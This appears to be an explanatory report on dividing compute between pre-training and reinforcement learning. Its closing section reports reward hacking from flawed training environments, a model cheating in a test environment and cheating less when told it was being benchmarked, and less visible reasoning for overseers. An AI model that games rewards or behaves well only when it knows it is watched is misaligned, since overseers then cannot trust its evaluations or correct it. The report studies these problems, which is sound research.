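Replacing pre-training with reinforcement learning therefore takes more and more compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well pre-trained model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning and a poorly pre-trained one gains 8. If the second starts 15 points behind, it needs about 75 times as much reinforcement learning to reach the first model's starting score. If the first model gets the same increase, it ends up about 19 points ahead.

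Shen and colleagues used the formula to simulate budgets they could not test. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million, which still leaves most of the compute for pre-training. SemiAnalysis puts pre-training at only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by the end of 2026, far below the simulated share, but its estimate covers everything the companies run.

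The best split of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning also depends on how performance is measured. When models had 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning added little except at the smallest size, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. This is consistent with the pass@k results in mathematics, where base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning as the number of attempts increases.

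On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, which Shen and colleagues call "tail discovery", and sometimes reinforced a wrong move. The fine-tuned model could already find a move with 4% probability, since 100 attempts would almost certainly include it. But it would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 16,000 attempts. Some of these gains may therefore count as capability creation, but data on single moves aren't enough to determine how many.

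The exact percentages are not a reliable guide for training a large language model. The simulated budgets went up to only 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶, and the formula applies only before scores begin to level off. The rewards were also perfectly accurate, unlike those from a reward model.

The basic relationship seems to extend beyond chess. Shen and colleagues took 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, pre-trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text, and used reinforcement learning to train each on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with a lower loss again reached higher scores after this training, and those with more pre-training improved faster.

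When pre-training has left out a basic skill, adding it later may save no compute. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning could not add missing retrieval and reasoning skills unless it lasted about as long as pre-training. Its 8-billion-parameter models needed a trillion pre-training tokens before they began to do even the simplest two-step reasoning without writing out the steps, such as finding the birthplace of a book's author. The paper recommends mixing examples of such reasoning into pre-training from early on. A developer who adds the skill later is in effect continuing pre-training. Kaplan expects a limit on pre-training loss to blur the line between stages in the same way, since laboratories could move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

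### Base-model strength and misbehaviour

Two models with the same score may also differ in how safely they behave. Kaplan argues that limiting only pre-training would push laboratories towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments. A flawed reward in even one of them can teach a model to maximise the reward instead of doing the task, and heavier optimisation makes this worse. Some recently reported alignment incidents involved environments with such flaws.

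As preliminary evidence, he published scores for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) from automated audits of four Claude models that had gone through the same post-training.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan's explanation is that a stronger base model generalises better from the examples of good behaviour it sees in post-training.

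A stronger model may also be better at noticing that it is being tested. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 scored highest of the four on awareness of being evaluated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the model in an environment that invited cheating, where it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test of a single environment, but a change that large could easily produce a difference of 0.12 in an audit score.

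In audits of Mythos 5.2, a model of the same generation as Fable 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic hasn't published figures showing how much better or worse the model behaved as a result, an omission that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes.

OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned because its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning as loss falls, which gives human overseers less to read. Kaplan accepts this but replies that monitoring models can get stronger along with the base models they monitor.

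His four scores are relevant to only half of his argument. Because the post-training process stayed the same while the base model varied, they are some evidence that a better base model helps, but not that more reinforcement learning harms. Testing the second claim would require comparing a small base model given heavy reinforcement learning with a large one given light reinforcement learning, matched on the capability index and put through the same audit.
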